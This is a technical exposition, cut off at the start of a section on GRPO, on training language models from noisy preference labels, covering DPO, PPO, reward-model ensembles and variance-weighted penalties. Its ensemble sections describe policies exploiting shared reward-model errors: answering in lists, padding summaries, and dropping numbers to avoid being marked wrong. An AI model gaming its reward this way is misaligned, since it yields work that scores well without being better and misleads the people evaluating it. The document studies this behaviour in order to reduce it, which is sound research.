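# Mean-based, worst-case and risk-aware methods for training language models on noisy preferences

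## Noisy preferences and three ways to handle them

Preference training pushes a language model towards responses that people judge to be better. Developers run it after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The training data is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response a judge preferred.

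Some of these labels are wrong because the judge misread the question, guessed, favored long answers, or was a language model with unusual biases. Developers then compute scores from the labels, which preserves these errors and adds new ones. Noisy preference supervision is the general term for training labels or rewards that sometimes differ from the intended judge's verdict.

A training method can handle noisy preferences in three ways. A mean-based method optimises the average of the uncertain rewards. A worst-case method optimises the lowest reward, or the highest loss, within the set of possibilities it guards against (the uncertainty set). A risk-aware method uses the shape of the whole distribution of outcomes, especially its two ends. Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, divide the field roughly along these lines. They propose a risk-aware method themselves, so they have a stake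 in how it compares with the others.

### How preference training works

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against that reward without letting it drift too far from where it started. The language model being trained is called the "policy" because it is a rule that gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability.

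The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from statistical work of 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge choosing one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

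With a gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. The better response wins 73% of comparisons with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. So the formula already allows for disagreement, since with a gap of 1 the worse response wins 27% of comparisons even if nobody makes a mistake.

The hidden score is unknown, so developers train a reward model to approximate it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual construction: take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number for a whole response, and minimise

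$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response moves above the rejected one.

Next comes the policy. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has it write responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

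Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the reference model. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, since an unpenalised policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

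A shorter route skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the algebra of the objective above. For its best possible policy, the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, and that term cancels in a Bradley-Terry gap. The log-ratio can therefore stand in for the reward, and the loss applies directly to the policy:

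$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

This loss gives a pair a weight close to zero in the update when the policy's implied ranking firmly matches the label, and close to one when it firmly contradicts the label. That is sensible with clean labels, since the model's mistakes get the most weight. But as Liang, Chen and colleagues point out in *ROPO* (2024), a pair that the policy already ranks correctly gets nearly the full weight if its label is backwards.

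Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, strengthened the KL penalty in DPO by raising $\beta$ and found that this generally gave no protection against simulated label noise. In some of their summarisation runs, it made the results worse.

### Four kinds of noise

Random flips are the simplest kind of noise. A misclick or a lapse of attention reverses the label with a fixed probability, the flip rate, regardless of what the pair contains. Liang and colleagues show that if the true preference probability is $P$ and the flip rate is $\eta$, an ideal model trained with DPO on the noisy labels learns $P + (1-2P)\eta$. For example, if 90% of judges would prefer a response and 30% of labels flip, the model learns a probability of 66%. The noise moves every probability towards one half, but none crosses it while $\eta$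 is below one half, so the order of the responses stays the same.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward ranks responses correctly, its optimal policy improves on the reference model. Both results describe an ideal optimum, but a model trained on a finite dataset can also memorise individual bad labels.

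Systematic annotator bias is harder to average out than random error. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. They prove that, for training a reward model, unequal error rates are equivalent to a single symmetric flip rate, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. The proof assumes that the error rate depends only on which response is truly better. An annotator who prefers long answers violates this assumption, because the errors depend on the text itself. Swapping positions doesn't remove that bias. A reward model can easily learn to favour length, and more data from the same annotator reinforces the preference.

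Another source of noise is reward-model error, which would exist even if every label were right. The reward model is an approximation learned from a finite set of pairs, and the policy keeps producing text unlike those pairs. Gao and colleagues simulate this error by adding Gaussian noise to a trusted score and choosing the winner by the noisy score. Labels then flip often when the two original scores are close and rarely when they are far apart. The researchers compared this noise with uniform random flips and with judges who choose at random with probabilities that depend on the quality gap, and found no significant difference in damage at the same overall noise rate. All three types of noise are unsystematic, so the result does not carry over to a judge with a systematic bias.

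Finally, another language model may have produced the label. This is common because human labelling is slow and expensive. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) took 155,577 human-labelled pairs from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and built a second dataset by replacing each human label with a model's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that model judges of the time often changed their verdict when two similar answers swapped places, and that some rated an answer higher after a rephrased copy of its list was added. Newer judges still agree with humans less often than humans agree with each other. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, *Rating Roulette* (2025) puts agreement between the Qwen 3 model and humans at 72%, against 83% between humans. Since one judge may label an entire dataset, its biases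 can recur throughout the data.

Asking several model judges helps somewhat, but even their unanimous labels can differ from the human consensus. In a grammar-correction task, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept only the pairs on which three model judges agreed. Where human annotators reached a consensus, the kept labels matched it 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the discarded ones. These figures come from only about 31 and 19 pairs, so the gap is uncertain.

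### How much of the data is wrong

Papers on robust preference training often open by saying that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites Gao and colleagues for this figure. Liang and colleagues cite seven works for it, including Gao and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues took their noise rates from earlier studies. Their table lists roughly 21 to 37% for reward models and 15 to 41% for AI judges, depending on the task. The only entry for human judges is 19 to 37%, on MT-Bench. It comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which measured how often people agreed with each other. Two randomly chosen people picked the same winner in 81% of cases when ties were left out and gave the same verdict in 63% when ties counted, so the 19% and 37% are rates of disagreement. Gao and colleagues also describe the judges as crowd workers,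 but they were 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom the MT-Bench study considered more skilled than crowd workers.

The rate at which judges disagree can overstate or understate how often they err. Suppose a pair has one right answer and two judges each miss it independently with probability $e$. They disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so a disagreement rate of 19% corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. But disagreement understates error when two judges share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. The 37% figure counts as noise every case in which one judge called a tie and the other saw a narrow win.

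*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.32% of annotations are ties in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. If annotators must choose between two responses they consider tied, the label is close to random, however careful they are.

Another common claim is that more than 25% of the labels are noise in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Im and Li repeat the claim in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) and credit it partly to Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their scores. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response scored higher, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label. There is some evidence, all of it from models, that many of these labels are backwards. GPT-4 agreed with the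 label in only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs where the reward models disagreed with it most strongly, compared with 95.6% where they agreed with it most strongly. Reversing the labels on the fifth of the training data that the reward models disagreed with most also improved the reward model.

The results differ by dataset. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had six public reward models vote on the labels of four datasets. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO after either removing or reversing the labels that a majority voted against, and scored its responses with a separate reward model. If the outvoted labels were backwards, reversing them should help.

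| Dataset | No cleaning | Outvoted pairs removed | Outvoted labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped only on Anthropic-HH and hurt on the other three, badly on PKU-SafeRLHF. So outside Anthropic-HH, the disputed pairs look more like ambiguous comparisons, or cases where the voting models were wrong, than like flipped labels.

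Reading the data by hand also turns up both plain mistakes and differences in judgement. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a subset of the Anthropic data and found some of each. In one mistaken label, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities, but the chosen response talks about board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Where the study's own annotators disagreed with each other, the main causes were subjective questions (28%), different criteria (29%) and different thresholds for the same criterion (37%). In other pairs both responses were bad, often harmful or false, and the original annotators had no way to reject both.

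The 20 to 40% figure is best read as a range for how often judges disagree. The share of labels that are actually backwards may well be smaller, and none of these works measures it directly. The difference matters because added noise does more damage when the noise rate is already high. In the simulations by Gao and colleagues, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate (the share of prompts on which the trained model beats the starting model) by less than ten points while the noise rate stayed below 30%. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The often-repeated warning that ten points of noise can lower the win rate by thirty points therefore applies to noise rates above 40%.

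### Mean, minimum, quantile and CVaR

Since nobody knows which labels are bad, a training method has several conflicting estimates of how good a response is. They might come from several reward models, or from a value model (also called a critic), which predicts at each token the response's final reward. The method has to reduce these estimates to an advantage, which measures how much better a token or response did than expected. The advantage sets the size and sign of the policy update.

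For example, two replies to the same prompt might each have five value estimates between 0 and 1. Reply A's estimates are all 0.5, while Reply B's are 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.62 | B |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| 40% quantile | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0.5 | 0.35 | A |
| Average of the worst 40% and best 40% | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

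The mean and minimum need no explanation. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies; with only five estimates, the second-lowest can serve as the 40% quantile. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst given share of outcomes. For $M$ estimates in ascending order $\theta_1 \le \dots \le \theta_M$ and a share $\alpha$ that covers a whole number $K = \alpha M$ of them,

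$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta_j$$

For B at 40%, this is $(0.1+0.6)/2 = 0.35$. The quantile and CVaR give different results here because the quantile doesn't depend on how low the values below it are. If the 0.1 were 0 or 0.5, the 40% quantile would still be 0.6.

CVaR also includes the minimum and the mean as special cases. It equals the minimum at 20%, where it covers only the lowest of the five estimates, and the mean at 100%. B scores 0.47 at 60% and 0.55 at 80%, so the choice switches from A to B as the percentage increases, and whoever sets $\alpha$ determines which is chosen.

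PPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt) correspond to the mean. Conservative Q-learning, robust Bellman updates and versions of DPO that train against the worst plausible labels correspond to the minimum. The two-tail average in the last row is only a simplified version of the risk-aware idea. DVPO instead shapes the tails while training its value model, then takes a plain mean when it updates the policy.

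The best rule depends on which estimate is wrong. Suppose the 0.1 was recorded backwards and should have been 0.9. B's average is then 0.78, well above A, and a method that uses the minimum or CVaR rejects the better reply. Zhu and colleagues criticize worst-case methods for this over-conservatism. If instead the 0.9 should have been 0.1, B's average drops to 0.46 and A is better, so the minimum and CVaR give the right choice, while the mean and the two-tail average give the wrong one.

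Doubting the 0.9 is not enough to make A the better choice, because B's other four estimates still average 0.55. A would be better only if the true value behind the 0.9 were below 0.3. The example therefore favours the mean if errors are independent and mostly small. The case for caution is much stronger when errors are shared. Four of the five reward models may have learned the same bias towards long answers from the same annotators, in which case B's four high scores repeat one mistake and the 0.1 is the only sound estimate. The five numbers are the same in all these cases, so a method that uses only these numbers has to assume what the noise is like.

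## PPO with an uncertain reward model

PPO raises the average reward and treats every reward as correct, so the policy learns any systematic error in the rewards. A common remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores into a single reward, without changing PPO itself.

### From a reward to an update

Given a prompt, the policy generates a response one token at a time. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated before step $t$. The reward model scores the complete response, and PPO assigns that score to the last token. Every earlier token has a reward of zero, apart from the KL penalty, which many implementations apply to each token.

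One score for several hundred tokens gives little information about which of them helped. The value model fills this gap by predicting the final reward before each token, so that a rise or fall in the prediction can count for or against the token in between. The temporal-difference error measures that change:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before the token, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), if the prediction is 0.5 before a token and 0.6 after it, the token's error is 0.1. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so the last token's error is the actual reward minus the last prediction.

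Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). It adds up the temporal-difference errors from a token onwards, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the advantage relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is its temporal-difference error, so the advantage of every token but the last depends only on the value model's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ with no discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value model's prediction before the token.

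PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding any further increase once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, and the same limit applies in the other direction. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy, but it does nothing about an advantage with the wrong sign. If the same error comes back in the next batch, PPO takes another step in the same wrong direction.

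### One wrong reward in three tokens

Suppose a good three-token response deserves a reward of 1, but the reward model gives it 0. The value model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 before the first, second and third tokens respectively, and there is no discounting.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference error, correct reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Temporal-difference error, wrong reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
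| Advantage at λ = 1, correct reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 1, wrong reward | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5, correct reward | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.5, wrong reward | −0.025 | −0.25 | −0.7 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the mistake lowers every advantage by a full point, so PPO makes all three good tokens less likely. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it lowers the last advantage by 1, the middle one by 0.5 and the first by 0.25. In general, an error of size $e$ in the final reward changes the advantage of a token $k$ steps earlier by $\lambda^k e$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this effect halves about every 14 tokens back from the end and falls below 1% of $e$ after 90.

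Lowering $\lambda$ gives this protection, but it weakens correct rewards at the same rate as incorrect ones. When the reward is correct, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the first token's advantage from 0.5 to 0.225.

The protection also depends on the value model, which learns from the same faulty rewards. Random flips do limited harm because they move the value model's predictions towards one half but keep their order, as they do with the probabilities that DPO learns. A bias towards length does more harm because the value model learns to predict a higher reward whenever a response looks likely to be long. A token that opens a needless extra paragraph then gets a positive temporal-difference error before any reward arrives. Lowering $\lambda$ does not remove this error, since it comes from the value model.

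In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained a dialogue assistant against a learned reward model and found that PPO's responses grew much longer while performance collapsed. PPO finished with an average score of 40.13%, compared with 83.80% for their own method, which trains the value model to filter out irrelevant information. They attribute the collapse largely to the longer responses. The result comes from one dataset, which they built themselves, but the noise came from a real reward model rather than simulated flips.

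### The value model as a baseline

At $\lambda = 1$ with no discounting, the value model is only a baseline: it changes the variance of the policy gradient and not its expectation. The gradient estimate for one response is

$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\,\big(R - V(s_t)\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$. The prediction $V(s_t)$ depends on the text before that token and not on the token itself. Averaged over all the tokens the policy might choose in a state $s$, its contribution is

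$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = V(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. A value model that predicted 17 for every state would give the same expected gradient as a perfect one. It would also give wildly variable updates, since every token's advantage would be around −16 or −17, and the policy would need a huge number of samples for the large terms to cancel.

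So at $\lambda = 1$, making the value model more accurate or more pessimistic cannot correct a bad reward on average. In the table above, other predictions would change the individual advantages at $\lambda = 1$, but the gap between the correct and the wrong reward would still be exactly 1. A method such as DVPO, which makes the value model more cautious, therefore needs $\lambda$ below 1 to alter the expected update through that model. The result is exact only for the first gradient step on freshly sampled responses. In later steps, the sign of the advantage affects whether clipping applies, so the value model has some influence even at $\lambda = 1$.

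The expected gradient still depends on the reward, so the kind of noise matters. If right-or-wrong rewards flip at random at a rate $\eta$ below one half, the expected gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, because the flips shrink every gap in expected reward by that factor. At a 20% flip rate, the policy moves in the right direction at 60% of the speed, with noisier steps. A systematic error changes the gradient's direction, and more samples only make the policy follow the wrong direction more reliably.

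### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in RLHF. Overoptimisation means that the policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while its true quality starts to fall. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

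$$\bar{R} - c \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar{R}\big)^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Having people judge response quality is expensive, so the researchers used a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human judge. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models (44 million parameters each in the main experiments) on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed. All five saw the same data, including the same reversed labels, and differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for 3,000 PPO steps.

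The study also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which needs no policy training. The policy generates $n$ responses, here up to 12,500, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With clean labels, all three ensembles reached a gold score about 30% above that of an average single reward model. With 25% of labels reversed, the gain was about 75%. In the noisy runs, selecting by the ensemble mean led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

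In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The mean performed worst with the smallest reward models, which had 7 million parameters. In PPO with noisy labels, its policy beat the single-model policies on only 50.8% of prompts, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. The standard deviations are around 3.5 points, so the difference between the minimum and the variance penalty is within the noise. The choice of rule made little difference in best-of-$n$ with the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, where the mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum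 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%.

With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble's five scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This shows why maximising the mean can fail, since it had let the policy drift towards responses that some of the reward models overrated.

In sample answers, the policies with higher gold scores were less repetitive but made factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeatedly said that it was a major hub. The minimum and variance-penalty policies also named the right airport and avoided the repetition, but they placed it 43 and 70 miles away, when the actual distance is about 14 miles.

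The design suited ensembles. Labels were reversed at random, and the gold model both supplied the original labels and did the final evaluation, so the labels had no systematic bias relative to the judge. Human annotators who like long answers would have introduced such a bias.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference labels a couple of months later and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, which let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

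The reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summary preferences was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one only 43% of the time if they shared pretraining and 26% if they did not. The preference data did not determine how to score the unusual responses found by searching many candidates.

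Bradley-Terry training determines only the gap between two responses' scores, so one reward model can score every response to a prompt two points lower than the others and fit the labels equally well. That model's score would then always be the minimum. To make the models comparable before combining their scores, the researchers added a loss term that pulls the scores of each pair towards a sum of zero.

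The table below gives best-of-$n$ win rates against the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. The ensembles have five members, each pretrained separately.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Dialogue, 220M | Dialogue, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
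| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, but the cautious rules beat the mean only on summaries, and only with the smallest models. At 3 billion parameters, the minimum's gain was about a third smaller than the mean's on summaries and nearly two thirds smaller on dialogue.

For PPO, Eisenstein and colleagues report the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not the minimum. Being more cautious than the mean again had no consistent benefit. On summaries with the 3-billion-parameter models and the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the evaluator's score from 2.37 to 2.40. On dialogue with the smallest models, also at their weakest penalty, it lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64. A single reward model scored −0.35 in that dialogue setting, so most of the improvement over a single model came from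 averaging.

The ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation. In summarisation with the smallest models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the mean ensemble's score from −0.34 to −0.82. The score with a single reward model fell further, from −0.46 to −1.78.

The researchers then looked for habits that the policies had picked up from all the reward models, and found five. The dialogue policy learned to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, among the preferred and the rejected alike, but after training the figure was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original. In a separate task, where policies were trained for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids numerical errors.

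No rule for combining the scores could have caught these habits, since the ensemble members agreed on them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. PPO pushes the policy into those distant regions, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The choice of evaluator can also hide the problem. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimisation in the PPO runs than evaluation with the T5 model, which was trained on that data.

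### When the minimum beats the mean

The two studies are easier to reconcile if each reward model's score has three parts:

$$R_i(y) = r(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)$$

Here $r$ is the true quality of response $y$, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_i$ is the error of model $i$ alone. Suppose five reward models compare two responses, and their individual errors are independent and normally distributed. Response A is ordinary, with a true quality of 1 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Response B is unlike anything in the training data, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the chance of choosing the wrong response in three cases. In the third, all five models overrate B by one point and closely agree, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

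| Rule | B is worse (quality 0.5) | B is better (quality 1.5) | B is worse (quality 0.5), but all models overrate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 31% | 31% | 96% |
| Mean of five | 14% | 14% | over 99% |
| Minimum of five | 1% | 73% | over 99% |

The lowest of five normally distributed scores lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean of their distribution. Taking the minimum therefore lowers B's score by 1.16 points and A's by only 0.23. This helps when B is a bad answer that some models happen to score too highly, but hurts when B is an unusual answer that really is better. If the scores for both responses were equally spread out, both would fall by the same amount, and the minimum would just be a noisier estimate than the mean of the five scores, with more than twice the variance.

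Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores beats taking the mean when the models disagree most about bad responses, but it lowers reward when they disagree about good ones. The first case is more common in PPO than in a random sample, because the policy searches for high scores and so finds responses whose scores have large positive errors. It finds more of them when the search is harder and the reward models are noisier. This fits the experiments, where caution helped most in PPO with tiny reward models and reversed labels, while the mean usually won in best-of-64 with 3-billion-parameter models.

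The reason for the lists is in the last column. A shared error $b$ adds equally to every score, so it shifts both the mean and the minimum by $b$ and cancels out of the variance. Averaging is slightly worse than using a single reward model, because it removes the individual noise that would occasionally have led to the right choice.

Some later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared PPO using three separate reward models with PPO using one model that has three output layers, and found similar gold scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to do this, such as training small adapters on a common base model, averaging the weights of several reward models, and using mixtures of specialised sub-networks. However, sharing most of a network may make the members' errors more alike. Eisenstein and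 colleagues found that shared pretraining alone made ensembles weaker.

### Using the variance to limit the update

Disagreement can also control how far the policy moves, without lowering the reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, keep the mean reward $\hat{R}$ and multiply the KL term for each response by the variance of its scores:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

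Making a response more likely therefore costs more when the reward models disagree about it.

The paper's main theorem compares the risk of two policies, where risk is the probability that the trained policy is no better than the reference model under the true reward. Both policies maximise the estimated reward while staying close to the reference model. Closeness is the sum of squared changes in probability for the first policy, while the second uses the same sum with each squared change weighted by the variance of that response's reward. The theorem states that the variance-weighted policy never has the higher risk.

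The proof works out both policies explicitly. Without weights, each response's probability changes in proportion to its estimated reward. With weights, it changes in proportion to the estimated reward divided by the variance, so an estimate with a variance of 4 moves the policy a quarter as far as an equal estimate with a variance of 1. The two risks are

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert r^*\rVert^2}{\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma\, r^*}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(-\sqrt{r^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}r^*}\right)$$

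where $r^*$ lists the true rewards, $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of the variances and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the risk with weights, on the right, is never larger. The two are equal if every response has the same variance, so the benefit comes entirely from differences in uncertainty. The permitted distance from the reference appears in neither formula. Variance weighting lowers the risk by changing the direction of the update, and a smaller step in the same direction would not have done so.

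In a simulation with three possible responses, the worst response had the most uncertain reward. Over 1,000 random draws, a policy that ignored the reward variances did worse than uniform random choice 39% of the time, while a policy that used them did worse 0.15% of the time.

The theorem assumes that reward errors are Gaussian and independent across responses, with mean zero and known variances. The proof leaves out the requirement that a policy's probabilities sum to one. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, include that requirement and allow errors to be correlated across responses. They prove that weighting by the full covariance matrix gives the lowest risk of any quadratic distance, provided the update is small enough that no probability reaches zero. The errors must still have mean zero. Both theorems use quadratic distances,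 so they apply only approximately to PPO with a weighted KL term.

In 2025 experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-weighted version for each of seven combinations of policy and reward model. The variance-weighted version lowered the estimated risk in all seven. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward heads, the risk fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral 7B, the largest drop was from 36% to 7% and the smallest was from 48% to 41%, with a different reward model. Average reward did not change significantly in any combination. The benefit was more consistent results between training runs, which matters to a developer who can do only one. For GPT-2, the researchers also tuned the penalties so that both methods ended at a similar KL divergence from the reference model, which makes it unlikely that the risk fell just because the variance-weighted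 policies stayed closer to that model.

Only the GPT-2 runs come close to testing real reward-model error, because a separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B scored the results. In the other six combinations, a language model gave each response a range of plausible ratings for its aesthetic value. PPO trained on a random number from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The noise therefore had zero mean and a variance that was known exactly, as the theorem assumes. The paper also lists a learning rate of $3.14 \times 10^{-9}$ for the Qwen 0.5B policies, about 4,500 times smaller than for GPT-2, so those policies may hardly have changed during training.

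The variance of raw reward scores can overstate how much reward models disagree about which response is better. Across ten reward models trained in the same way, the 2024 paper reports an average variance of 4.71 for the scores of preferred responses to reasoning prompts, on a scale from 1 to 20. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was only 0.09. Almost all of the disagreement was an offset shared by both responses, which doesn't affect their ranking, so a penalty based on the raw scores would hold the policy back unnecessarily on these prompts. On ordinary chat prompts, the variance of the gap was 2.37, so the models did disagree about the ranking there.

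The weighted KL term is too weak when the reward models share an error. If ten reward models all overrate lists, their scores for a list agree, so the variance is small. The term is then weakest for the responses that the policy should be slowest to adopt.

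## GRPO when right answers are marked wrong

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, works like PPO without a value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Developers use GRPO mostly for maths and code, where a program called a verifier checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the evidence on how noise affects GRPO comes from RLVR and concerns verifiers that reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and only a little of it involves preferences.

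### The group as a baseline

For each prompt the policy writes $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. If their rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

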